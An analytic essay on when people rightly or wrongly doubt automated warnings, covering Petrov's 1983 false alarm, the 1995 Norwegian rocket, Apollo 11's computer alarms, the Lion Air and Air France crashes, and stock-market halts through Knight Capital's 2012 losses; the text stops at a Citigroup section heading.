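Petrov most often cited the small number of missiles as his reason for doubt. He had learned in briefings that an American attack would be massive, since a small one would leave the Soviet Union able to destroy much of the United States in return. Invented figures can show why this cue was strong. Suppose one real attack in a hundred would begin with about five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show about that many. Seeing five would then divide the odds of a real attack by 50, so an officer who had thought an attack as likely as not would now put the probability at about 2%.

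The report of only five missiles was not conclusive evidence of a false alarm. Blair (2014) describes secret American studies which found that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the leaders of the United States and cut off their launch orders. A Soviet officer could reasonably fear a similar American attack. Missiles fired from submarines would have suited such an attack better than missiles from Montana because they would have arrived sooner, but the Oko satellites were not watching the oceans. Petrov also disbelieved the satellite's report of five launches while assuming that it would have detected hundreds more if they had occurred. A detector dazzled by sunlight might have missed real launches.

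The missing plume may have been better evidence, because Petrov knew from experience what a real launch looked like, whereas nobody had ever seen a nuclear attack. He had often watched American test launches, which appeared on the monitors as a bright, funnel-shaped plume. He saw no plume that night, and according to Libak this made him seriously doubt the computer. But it is unclear whether anyone could have seen one. The BBC reports that operators told Petrov they had registered no missiles, while Chatham House reports that poor weather prevented a visual check. The missing plume was strong evidence of a false alarm if the view was clear, but meant almost nothing if it was obscured.

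Petrov told Libak that just before midnight he had also noticed the line between day and night dividing the United States on his screen. He thought the abrupt change of light might have upset the satellite's calculations. This was close to the later explanation that sunlight caused the alarm. But the line would have come into the satellites' view every day, with or without an attack, so it was weak evidence. By the time of the interview, Petrov had known about the sunlight for some twenty years, which may have shaped his memory. The line cannot have been where he remembered it, because midnight in Moscow is afternoon throughout the continental United States. Forden and colleagues place it across the North Pole.

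Petrov had better grounds for thinking the system unreliable. The Soviet Union put Oko into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), and Petrov had spent several weeks fixing faults in its main computer. That gave him a reason to discount any warning from Oko, but it did not show that this one was false. Petrov told Libak that a false alarm had seemed impossible at the time because the system had never produced one in a serious situation.

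The computer's high reliability rating made Petrov more suspicious. He told the BBC that a detection had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that this one could have passed them all in those conditions. Most operators would take a high rating as a reason to believe a warning, and only someone who knew the software well could treat it as a symptom of a fault. If Petrov remembered this correctly, it was the reason that drew most on his expertise, but it does not appear in his long interview with Libak nine years earlier.

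The popular account is weakest on radar. Petrov and many later writers list the lack of radar confirmation among his reasons for doubting the alarm. The times below, based mainly on estimates by Forden and colleagues, show when each source could have helped if the attack had been real.

| Approximate minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The missile climbs high enough for the satellite to see it |
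| Under 6 | Petrov judges the alarm false |
| 9–11 | Petrov's time for reaching a judgement runs out |
| 15 | Soviet radars can first detect the missile |
| 30 | The warhead arrives |

Petrov reached his judgement less than five minutes after the alarm began, according to a note printed with Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. The timing comes from an interview with David Hoffman of the Washington Post. At that point the radars would not have detected missiles even if some were on their way, so the lack of a detection gave him no reason to change his estimate. It became informative only later, while he was waiting to learn whether he had been right. He told the BBC that he relaxed after 23 minutes.

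The American requirement for two physically different kinds of sensor would not have helped Petrov either, unless his superiors were willing to wait. The political background also made an attack easier to believe. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and Soviet leaders had spent two years looking for signs of an American first strike.

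Petrov told TIME that he put the chances of a real attack at 50-50 and did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. That figure is hard to reconcile with his reasoning about five missiles. With the invented numbers above, he would have had to start out 98% sure of an attack to end up at 50-50. He may have meant by "50-50" only that he did not know.

Even at 50-50, however, his override was justified. Confirming a false attack might have contributed to a nuclear war, while failing to confirm a real one would have left his superiors without confirmation for perhaps ten minutes, until the radars detected it. His report is easier to criticise, because he told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned when he was less certain than that. But a report of even odds would have left the decision to people who knew less about the software.

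### An analyst at the console

Petrov was deputy head of a department that worked on the warning system's algorithms, and his ordinary job was to improve the system's software. He took 12-hour shifts at the console to keep in practice, and he had written the instructions for the technical staff. Several of his reasons for doubting the alarm depended on this work. An officer who knew only the console would have seen that the system reported five missiles, and perhaps that the plume was missing, but would have had little basis for finding the reliability rating suspicious.

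Petrov thought his education mattered as well. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with civilian training and that his colleagues "were taught to give and obey orders". Bruce Blair, who met him, agreed that nobody had conditioned Petrov to accept a computer's assessment as final. Still, another officer might not have confirmed the attack either. Petrov told Libak in 2004 that it was difficult to know whether others would have acted differently, though in 2013 he told the BBC that his country had been lucky to have him on shift.

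Protocol required Petrov to base his decision on the computer's readings, but it left the judgement to him, and no rule set how long he could think. He could reach his superior at once, and the superior was calm and let him work. After the alarm, a senior officer praised him and promised to recommend him for a medal. An investigating commission then reprimanded him for failing to keep the log properly, and he never received the medal. Petrov thought that the commission wanted a scapegoat, and that rewarding him would have meant blaming the system's eminent designers.

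### Whether he prevented a war

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces who co-wrote the 2000 article, does not think that Petrov prevented a war. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically, and there were at least three levels above Petrov: the air defence forces, the general staff and the national leadership. False alarms were fairly common, and officers had procedures for checking them. If everyone had believed this one, the leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, which would only have allowed a launch order to be transmitted. They would have given the launch order itself only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

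In the popular account, Soviet leaders would have fired while the American missiles were still in the air. Blair supports part of this, writing that the Soviet Union followed the United States in adopting a policy of launch on warning. Testimony from General Ivan Yesin, who worked at the headquarters of the Soviet missile forces in 1983, fits both this account and the view that leaders would have waited for explosions. In an interview for Flashback Television's *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse*, he recalled that missile officers worried that the leader would take too long to decide, and that in exercises the decision took about three minutes. Hurrying makes little sense if the plan was always to wait for explosions. But Yesin also expected enough missiles to survive in the Asian part of the country for a weaker retaliation afterwards.

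Podvig's conclusion does not depend entirely on which of them is right about the policy. Even leaders willing to launch on warning could have waited for the radars. About 15 minutes into the supposed attack, the radars would have shown no missiles, and the leaders would have had another 15 minutes to decide. To launch, they would have had to respond to a reported attack of five missiles on the evidence of a new satellite system alone, when they had time to check.

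He is less convincing if he means that the levels above Petrov were certain to judge the alarm correctly. Earlier that month the Soviet command had ordered a fighter pilot to fire on the Korean airliner, believing it to be an American spy plane, although the pilot had reported its flashing lights. A nuclear launch would have required far more evidence, but officers in the same chain of command had just acted on a mistaken identification. A preliminary command would also have been dangerous, because it would have removed one barrier to a launch during a very tense month. In 2000, Podvig and his co-authors had themselves called the alarm "all but disastrous".

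Podvig still credits Petrov with "courage and guts", and rightly. Petrov worked in a rigid hierarchy and contradicted a computer that the Soviet authorities were proud of, without being sure he was right. He could not have known how his superiors would respond if he confirmed the warning, and it is still impossible to know.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars raised an alarm and satellites gave officers a reason to doubt it, the reverse of what happened in 1983. Norwegian and American scientists had launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was larger than the rockets usually launched there and flew much higher.

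On radar, the 1995 rocket looked like a Trident, the missile carried by American submarines. In Forden and colleagues' reconstruction, the rocket's burnt-out third stage coasted into view behind the fourth, much as a Trident's discarded first stage would trail the rest of the missile. The fourth stage then burned at about the height and speed of a Trident's second stage, and the nose cone came off where a Trident's would. The rocket was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. A warhead exploding there at high altitude could have blinded the radars just before a larger attack, so Russian officers had a reason to take a single missile seriously. Anyone who dismissed it on the grounds that nobody starts a war with five missiles would have overlooked that danger.

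Norway had announced the launch by letter weeks in advance. Chatham House dates the letter to 21 December 1994 and reports that it gave the launch site, the expected impact areas and a launch window from 15 January to 10 February. A Norwegian scientist quoted in McKevitt's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026) gave the date as 14 December. The radar crews never received the information. The Russian foreign ministry may have failed to pass it on, or the letter may have been lost in the post.

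Officers therefore had to identify the rocket from its flight. One later told a Russian newspaper that it was heading towards Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, and so called for no extraordinary action. The satellites also showed that no missiles had left the American fields, which made a blinding attack hard to understand. But the satellites could not rule out a submarine attack, because Russia had no reliable coverage of the Atlantic and Pacific. Forden and colleagues think this may be why Russian leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it neared its highest point, before ending the alert.

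People still disagree about how dangerous those minutes were. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called them "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", because President Boris Yeltsin had opened the briefcase for authorising a nuclear launch. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used it for the first time, to contact his generals and follow the rocket. Podvig rates the danger at three out of ten. He doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin, and told Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) that officials may well have staged the scene with the briefcase the day after the launch.

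Both Yeltsin and the military had reasons to make the alarm sound important. Russia was fighting badly in Chechnya, and Yeltsin complained that the media kept calling its army weak. The forces that ran the warning system were trying to stop a rival service from taking control of it. Other Russian officials, who also had a reputation to protect, played the alarm down. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, may have given the most useful testimony. He accepted that the alarm had activated the briefcase but reported that the alert did not even reach the crews at missile bases. If he was right, Yeltsin may well have opened the briefcase, but Russia was still several steps from a launch.

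The satellite evidence that helped officers doubt the alarm soon became harder to get. By 2000 most of the Oko satellites had failed or were drifting out of position, and the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that the rest could watch the American missile fields for no more than 17 hours a day. An officer who saw the same radar echo during a gap in coverage would have had no such evidence.

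## Alarms in cockpits and mission control

Aircraft and spacecraft usually record instrument readings and voices, so investigators of their alarms depend less on memory than Petrov's interviewers did. Such records exist for the computer alarms during the first moon landing, for a false stall warning on two successive flights of a Lion Air aircraft, the second of which crashed, and for a true stall warning that an Air France crew never acted on.

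### The computer alarms of Apollo 11

On 20 July 1969 Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were about 33,500 feet above the moon when their guidance computer displayed the code 1202, which they had never seen in training. Armstrong asked mission control for a reading and heard, "We're Go on that alarm." In the annotated transcript *The First Lunar Landing* (Jones, 1995), the answer comes 27 seconds after he first reported the alarm, although the transcript's times can be off by ten seconds or more.

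The alarm reported a real problem. Adler (1998), who programmed part of the lunar module's flight software, explains the cause in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms*. The computer had 2,048 words of rewritable memory. Each job used one of seven 12-word blocks, and a job that needed more space also used one of five 44-word blocks. During the descent a radar switch was in the wrong position, so the computer kept scheduling jobs to process rendezvous data that did not exist. It raised alarm 1202 when no small block was free for a new job, and alarm 1201 when no large block was free. In both cases it restarted itself, resumed the essential work (such as steering the engine) close to where it had stopped, and dropped the useless radar jobs.

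The controllers therefore had no reason to doubt the signal. They had to decide whether it called for an abort, and two weeks earlier they had made the wrong decision in a simulation. On 5 July Richard Koos, who supervised NASA's simulations, deliberately set off a 1201 alarm during a practice landing, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)*. Monash Lens' *Koos control* adds that the alarm had not come up in any earlier simulation. Steve Bales, the 26-year-old guidance officer, could not work out what it meant and aborted the landing. Koos reprimanded him and the flight director, Gene Kranz, and the next day gave the team four more hours of training on such alarms.

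Kranz then told Bales to write down every alarm the computer could produce. Bales passed the job to Jack Garman, an engineer in a support room, who wrote a list by hand and kept it under the glass of his console. When Bales asked him about the 1202, Garman looked it up. In *Jack Garman, NASA Engineer Who 'Saved' Apollo 11 from Alarms, Dies*, Pearlman (2016) quotes his later summary of the entry: "if it doesn't reoccur too often, we're fine."

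Bales could answer in seconds because he and Garman had done most of the thinking in advance. They also had good evidence for the answer, since MIT's programmers had tested the restarts extensively before releasing the software. But they still had to judge what counted as "too often". MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969) lists five alarms, at 316, 356, 552, 578 and 594 seconds into the powered descent. The last three came within 42 seconds, which might have seemed like a lot. Garman recalled shouting "Same type!" when the 1201 appeared, but he gave no figure for how many would have been too many. The controllers could also see from the spacecraft's data that the descent was going well, which presumably reassured them.

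Bales was free to make the call himself. In *Oral History 3 Transcript*, Kranz (1999) says he expected controllers to make correct calls in their own fields within seconds, and that they had to learn to decide "short of certainty". He had learned in a simulation not to decide for them. When a flight dynamics officer hesitated over how to abort a launch, Kranz made the choice for him and got it wrong. The simulated spacecraft came down in Spain, on mountains higher than the altitude at which its parachutes opened. During the real landing, according to Pearlman, Charlie Duke, the astronaut who spoke to the crew, passed on Bales's "go" before Kranz had responded.

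The two astronauts were less well prepared. Aldrin, who looked after the lunar module's systems, later said that nobody had told him which alarms were safe to fly through. Armstrong explained at a press conference that simulations contained so many failures that crews were usually "spring-loaded to the abort position", but that on the real flight they were spring-loaded to land. Failures are far more common in training than in flight, so crews who train in simulators can come to expect too many of them. But the astronauts would have wanted to land just as much if the computer had been about to fail, so they needed Bales and Garman to tell them that it was not.

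### A false stall warning on Lion Air 043

On the evening of 28 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX flew from Denpasar, in Bali, to Jakarta as flight 043. The next morning the same aircraft left Jakarta as flight 610 and crashed into the sea about 11 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, reconstructed both flights in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019).

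On both flights, the left sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, read about 21 degrees too high. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The faulty reading set off the captain's stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and corrupted the speed and altitude on his display. Once the pilots had retracted the flaps, it also activated MCAS, a program that pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS used only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration, so neither crew had learned about it.

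The stick shaker on flight 043 started as the aircraft left the ground and continued for the whole 96-minute flight to Jakarta. The captain held the nose at 15 degrees and kept take-off thrust, a combination that normally keeps an airliner climbing whatever the speed display shows. He compared his display with the first officer's and with a standby instrument. The disagreement between the two displays showed only that at least one was wrong, but the standby instrument supported the first officer's, so the captain gave the first officer the controls.

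He may already have suspected the instruments on his own side, because an engineer had told him before departure that the left sensor had been replaced after earlier faults on the captain's display. KNKT puts the comparison of the two main displays before the handover in its narrative, but in its analysis it puts the handover first and takes this as a sign that he had the earlier problems in mind. If the analysis is right, he first doubted his instruments because of the aircraft's history, and the comparison then confirmed his doubt.

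Disbelieving the stall warning did not stop MCAS from pushing the nose down. As the captain reached for the handbook, an off-duty Lion Air pilot in the cockpit's spare seat told him that the aircraft was diving. The first officer found the control column too heavy to hold. The captain noticed that the stabiliser moved nose-down again a few seconds after each correction, so he treated it as a runaway and switched off the electric trim, the motor that moves the stabiliser. This took the crew 3 minutes and 40 seconds, during which MCAS activated 12 times. A few minutes later he switched the motor back on and the nose-down movement returned almost at once, which was good evidence that he had found the source of the trouble. He switched it off again, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

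Few pilots would have met this fault before. Boeing knew of about 25 stick-shaker activations during or soon after take-off on its 737s in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, most of them due to failed sensors. The records don't include how many true stall warnings there were at that stage of flight, so they can't be used to calculate the warning's positive predictive value. But the captain could see that the reading behind this warning was probably wrong, which was better evidence than a general rate.

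The captain of flight 043 was justified in overriding the stall warning, but his decision to fly on to Jakarta for another hour and a half with it active is harder to defend, and the safe landing does not justify it. None of the three checklists he used included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport, and he took this as permission to continue, although the off-duty pilot had raised the question of turning back. Boeing had records of 27 flights by 737s on which the stick shaker activated. Eighteen returned, three diverted, five continued, and the outcome of one is unknown. KNKT calls the decision to continue "highly unusual" for a crew that also had a runaway stabiliser. A shaker that never stops can also make it harder to notice a real stall warning. On one of the other flights that continued, the crew disconnected the faulty shaker partly so that the warning on the other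 side would work normally.

### What the crew of Lion Air 610 lacked

After landing, the captain reported in the maintenance log that the speed and altitude displays had disagreed and that a pressure warning light had come on. He left out the stick shaker, which he thought was a consequence of those faults, and the fact that he had switched off the electric trim. The switches were back in their normal position, so the engineer could not tell from them that the trim had been off. The captain also filed an electronic safety report, in which he did mention trim "running to the wrong direction". The airline's safety department acknowledged it at about 8.30 the next morning, two hours after the crash.

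The engineer in Jakarta worked from the incomplete log. He flushed part of the system that measures air pressure, ran a test, and released the aircraft. The repair procedures for the logged faults did not include a test of the angle-of-attack readings. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have led him to that test, but a software error limited the alert to aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which Lion Air had chosen not to have.

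The pilots of flight 610 therefore took off with little idea of what might happen. The cockpit recorder captured no discussion of the previous flight's faults. Once airborne, they had some reason to doubt the stall warning, because the aircraft was fairly level and its speed was high. The first officer sensibly sought independent confirmation by asking air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. But the altitude on the controller's screen came from the aircraft's own transmitter. Only the ground speed was independent, because the radar system calculated it from the aircraft's movement. The ground speed of 322 knots was some evidence against a stall, but it did not explain why the nose kept dropping.

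The captain asked for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, whose first steps pilots are supposed to know by heart. The first officer did not carry them out, and nearly four minutes passed before he found the checklist and began reading. Meanwhile the controller, who did not regard a flight control problem as an emergency, gave the crew eight heading changes. The pilots never declared an emergency, whereas the captain of flight 043 had made an urgency call within minutes of take-off.

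For just over five minutes, the captain of flight 610 trimmed the nose back up each time MCAS pushed it down, more than 20 times in all. He kept control but did not tell the first officer what he was doing, and KNKT could not establish why. He then handed over the controls. The next automatic nose-down trim lasted eight seconds, and the first officer countered it with one second of nose-up trim. The recordings end a minute after the handover.

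The pilots of flight 043 had never heard of MCAS, but they recognised what it was doing and stopped it. Flight 610 involved the same aircraft and sensor fault, but the crews differed in several ways. Flight 043 had a third pilot and a captain who knew about the replaced sensor and gave the controls to the pilot with good instruments within minutes. On flight 610, the first officer's training records already noted difficulties with handling the aircraft and choosing the right checklist. Any of these differences could have been decisive, and one flight of each kind is not enough to show which mattered most. The third pilot is an attractive explanation because he noticed the dive, but the captain of flight 610 also called for help. About three and a half minutes before the crash, he asked for an engineer on board to come to the cockpit, and the recorder picked up the words "look what happened".

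Switching off the electric trim did not guarantee survival either. In March 2019 an angle-of-attack sensor failed on another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the aircraft again pushed its own nose down. According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary findings, the crew performed the runaway-stabiliser procedure, but trimming by hand did not work. They lost control and crashed. Boeing said in 2019 that it was changing MCAS to act only if both sensors agreed, and only once in response to a false reading.

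### The true warning on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The captain had left two copilots at the controls. The accident sequence began at 2:10:05, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board. These timings come from the final report by France's accident investigators, the BEA, as summarised in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

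When the speed displays on Air France Flight 447 became unreliable, the pilot at the controls raised the nose sharply. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot mentioned it.

It is uncertain whether the crew doubted the warning or hardly noticed it. The Flight Safety Foundation, summarising the investigation, says that they either thought the warnings were spurious or mistook the shaking of the airframe for a sign that they were flying too fast. If they thought the warnings were spurious, they wrongly overrode them, but if they were too overloaded to take them in, they made no decision about them.

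The pilots had just watched their speed displays fail, so it would have been understandable for them to doubt the stall warning. But the warning used the angle-of-attack sensors, not the blocked probes, so the failure was a weaker reason for doubt than it must have seemed. The pilots could not easily check the warning because the A330 did not display the angle of attack directly.

However, the two kinds of measurement were not completely separate. ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447* includes the investigators' explanation that the aircraft's systems ignored the angle of attack when the measured speed was below 60 knots. As the stall deepened, the measured speed fell below that limit and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. *Flying* magazine reports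 that the BEA thought this had probably contributed to the pilots' confusion. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose caused a stall and that raising it ended the stall.

This flaw cannot explain why the pilots failed to respond in the first 54 seconds, when the warning was continuous, but it does help to explain why they never recovered later. It also deprived the captain, who was best placed to take a fresh look, of the clearest evidence of what was wrong. He returned to the cockpit about 90 seconds after the trouble began, and the warning stopped within seconds.

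Even a pilot who thought the warning was probably false had good reason to lower the nose. At 38,000 feet there was plenty of height to lose, so a needless response would have done little harm compared with an unrecovered stall. But a pilot who believed the aircraft was already flying too fast would have thought lowering the nose was dangerous, since it would increase the speed further. On Flight 043, by contrast, the false warning began just after take-off, when lowering the nose could have been fatal.

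### Cues, rehearsal, time and crew

| | Apollo 11 | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | True | False | False | True |
| Main cues | Known alarm code; descent going well | Standby instrument; recently replaced sensor | High speed and level attitude | Continuous warning, shaking and rapid loss of height |
| Preparation | Similar alarm rehearsed two weeks earlier | Airspeed and runaway-stabiliser procedures; no training on MCAS | Same procedures, poorly remembered; no training on MCAS | No high-altitude training for unreliable airspeed |
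| Time | About 27 seconds to the decision | 3 min 40 s to switch off the trim | About 11 minutes in all | 4 min 23 s in all |
| Help beyond the two pilots | Mission control | Off-duty pilot throughout | Engineer, near the end | Captain, after about 90 seconds |

More time did not reliably lead to better decisions. Bales had the least time, but he could use it because he had prepared for the question. The crew of flight 610 had three times as long as the crew of flight 043 needed, but they spent most of it controlling the aircraft, searching for a checklist and answering the controller.

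Rehearsal seems to help most when it reproduces the confusion a fault causes as well as the fault itself. Koos did this by giving Bales a code he could not interpret during a simulated landing. When Boeing tested how pilots would cope with an unwanted MCAS activation, its engineers moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would have, but they left out the stick shaker and the disagreeing displays that a bad sensor would also have caused. Boeing concluded that pilots would recognise the problem easily, and its safety analysis assumed they would respond within seconds. The crews on the actual flights did start pulling back on the column within two or three seconds, but even the crew of flight 043 took minutes to find the cause.

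Aldrin made a similar complaint about his own training. He told Jones that things in the simulator either worked or failed, but during the landing the radio kept cutting in and out, a distraction that training rarely reproduced. The stall warning on Air France 447 was also intermittent, and training with a steady warning would not have prepared anyone for one that stopped as the stall got worse.

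Measuring how much such rehearsal helps on average requires controlled experiments. Apollo's rehearsal also depended on knowledge that few crews have. Garman could list every alarm because the computer had a fixed set of codes and engineers had tested what happened after each restart. The list gave Bales responses to specific codes rather than a general scepticism, and the response to a different code could have been to abort. No airline could have prepared a similar entry for a false MCAS activation while its pilots and instructors did not know MCAS existed.

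## Trading halts and order warnings in financial markets

When prices move too far or too fast, stock exchanges' systems stop trading automatically, and people use the pause to work out what went wrong. An aircraft's stall warning, by contrast, leaves the response to the pilot. Trading firms have their own pauses, and their order systems also warn traders about unusual orders, much as a cockpit alarm would.

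| Mechanism | Trigger | Effect | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 share index falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | All share trading stops for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20% | No trader or firm |
| Price band | A share's price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average | Trading in that share stops for at least five minutes | No trader or firm |
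| Firm's own pause | Prices, losses or data look wrong to the firm's software | The firm stops trading | The firm's staff |
| Order warning | An order exceeds a size or price limit | A "soft" limit warns the trader; a "hard" limit blocks the order | The trader, for soft limits only |

An exchange can reasonably halt trading long before anyone is sure a price is wrong, because a short pause usually does little harm. But needless halts have drawbacks. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, warned in *Testimony of James J. Angel* (2010) that stopping the whole market during a sudden fall could frighten the public into selling more when it reopened.

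### Doubting the data on 6 May 2010

Angel was talking about the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to Schapiro (2010), who then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Dow Jones index was down 3.9% at 2:42 p.m. and lost another 5.5% in the next five minutes.

The fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500. Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser, explained in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010) that offers to buy it had fallen from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to about 1,000. The futures exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, which was too short for anyone to investigate. Buyers returned anyway, and CME Group, which runs the exchange, reports that the price rose about 4% in three minutes. One episode cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the recovery did not depend on the largest known seller stopping.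 That firm sold half of its 75,000 contracts after 2:45, while the price was rising.

On May 6, 2010, exchanges had no common rule for pausing trading in individual shares. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. Many trading firms' systems stopped automatically, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. Staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, interviewed these firms for joint findings published in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The firms worried most about whether their data were sound. They also checked how close they were to their loss and position limits, and whether their systems could handle the volume. Some worried that exchanges would later cancel trades. A firm that had bought shares cheaply and resold them would still owe the shares if only its purchase was cancelled.

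Most of the firms that Berman's team interviewed took prices directly from each exchange, so delays in the public data feed did not greatly affect them. But a direct feed could confirm only that people were trading at a price, not that there was a good reason for the price. Many firms told the investigators that they could not trade if the data were faulty and did not necessarily want to if the fall was real, so it hardly mattered to them which was the case.

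Some of the firms demanded a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, others offered to trade fewer shares, and a significant number withdrew completely. Some switched to manual trading but could keep up with only a few shares.

On 6 May, the firms' doubts helped make the extreme prices real, because sell orders kept arriving after many of the usual buyers had left. An officer's doubts about a missile warning have no such effect on whether missiles are coming. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% one minute and 36% the next, then rose by more than 25% in five minutes. Berman was astonished that there was not $25 million in the whole market to buy them at the 23% discount. Firms that returned at that point would have made money and limited the fall, but each had a reasonable case for staying out because it could not tell whether the others would come back.

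That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made at least 60% away from the security's price at 2:40. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. The rule was easy to apply, but it didn't cover people who had sold Procter & Gamble at the bottom, because the stock had fallen less than 60%.

The SEC then introduced a uniform five-minute pause for any large stock that moved 10% within five minutes. This system also produced false alarms, and by December Angel was complaining that mistaken trades had set off many of them. Price bands later replaced it and dealt with the problem by blocking trades outside a permitted range, which works only if the computers calculate that range correctly.

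### Faulty price bands on 3 June 2024

On 3 June 2024, the Consolidated Tape Association, which distributes prices and price bands for NYSE-listed shares, had problems with the bands from 9:30 to 10:27 a.m. In a statement quoted by The Stack (2024), it linked the problems to a possible fault in new software. The problems halted trading in about 40 shares, according to Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke (2024) in *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%*. At about 9:50, the price of Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares fell within seconds from about $622,000 to about $185, the brokerage Interactive Brokers (2024) later told the SEC.

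There was good evidence that the Berkshire price was wrong. Sharecast's *NYSE technical glitch prompts trading halt on Berkshire Hathaway shares* (2024) reported that the Class B shares were down only 1.1%. Since an owner can exchange each Class A share for 1,500 Class B shares, Class A could hardly become almost worthless while Class B held its value. Jonathan Corpina, who worked on the exchange floor, told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that he found it confusing that only a few shares were affected, and that he assumed the exchange would cancel the bad trades. The exchange did cancel them, but Corpina had no power to restart trading. The association fixed the bands by switching to a backup data centre that still ran the old software.

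It is less clear how anyone could trade at $185. Joe Saluzzi, a trader quoted by Markets Media (2024), objected that even with faulty bands, a seller should first have traded with all the buyers offering more.

During the halt, some Interactive Brokers clients placed orders to buy at whatever price was available, presumably expecting to pay about $185. Trading resumed at $648,000, and the price reached $741,971 within 98 seconds. Fortune (2024) reports that NYSE cancelled the trades at or below $603,718.30, which was about 3% below the price before the plunge. But NYSE refused to cancel the later purchases, some of which were at 19% above the price before the plunge.

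Interactive Brokers complained to the SEC that the rules gave exchanges no discretion to cancel trades made inside the published bands. The firm had taken over many of its clients' trades at its own expense, so it had a financial interest in the argument. If it was right, exchange officials could not have cancelled those purchases, however absurd they thought the prices. Angel raised a different problem on social media, asking how anyone could undo a halt afterwards. Although an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade, it has no way to give investors back the time when they were unable to sell.

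### China's four-day circuit breaker

A new circuit breaker took effect in China's stock markets on 4 January 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. The index fell through both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule altogether.

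The falls were real, so the regulators were rejecting only the prescribed response. The two limits were so close together that anyone who saw the first halt had a reason to sell quickly before the second one closed the market. The commission blamed this "magnet effect", but it cannot have been the only cause of the selling, because prices fell much further that month after the regulators suspended the circuit breaker. The override was still reasonable because the rule had closed the market on two of its first four days, and suspending it was easy to reverse.

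### Why correct overrides are hard to find

There seems to be no well-documented case of someone rightly overriding a false trading halt. There is less evidence of correct overrides here than in aviation or medicine, partly because traders have no authority to restart an exchange. Staff can restart their own firm's systems, and some probably did so correctly on 6 May 2010, but firms have commercial reasons to keep such decisions private. As in other fields, routine correct overrides of order warnings leave little record. It can also be hard to work out afterwards what the right price would have been.

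Regulators do investigate expensive failures, and their findings on Knight Capital and Citigroup show how firms can miss warnings that are true.

### Knight Capital's unread emails

The brokerage Knight Capital handled about a tenth of American share trading. In July 2012 a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, leaving an old function called Power Peg in place. On 1 August that server began sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through. In 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million.

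The first signs were 97 emails that one of Knight's systems sent to staff from about 8:01, before the market opened at 9:30. They named the order router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Staff did not override a warning, because they had not recognised the emails as one. The emails look damning in hindsight because Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003. How much they should have worried staff that morning depends partly on how many similar emails arrived on days when nothing was wrong.

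Once trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen did not display the limit, raised no automatic alert and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, so those who could see that something was wrong had no agreed point at which to stop trading before investigating. The firm stayed connected to the market while technicians looked for the fault.

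### Citigroup's 711 warnings

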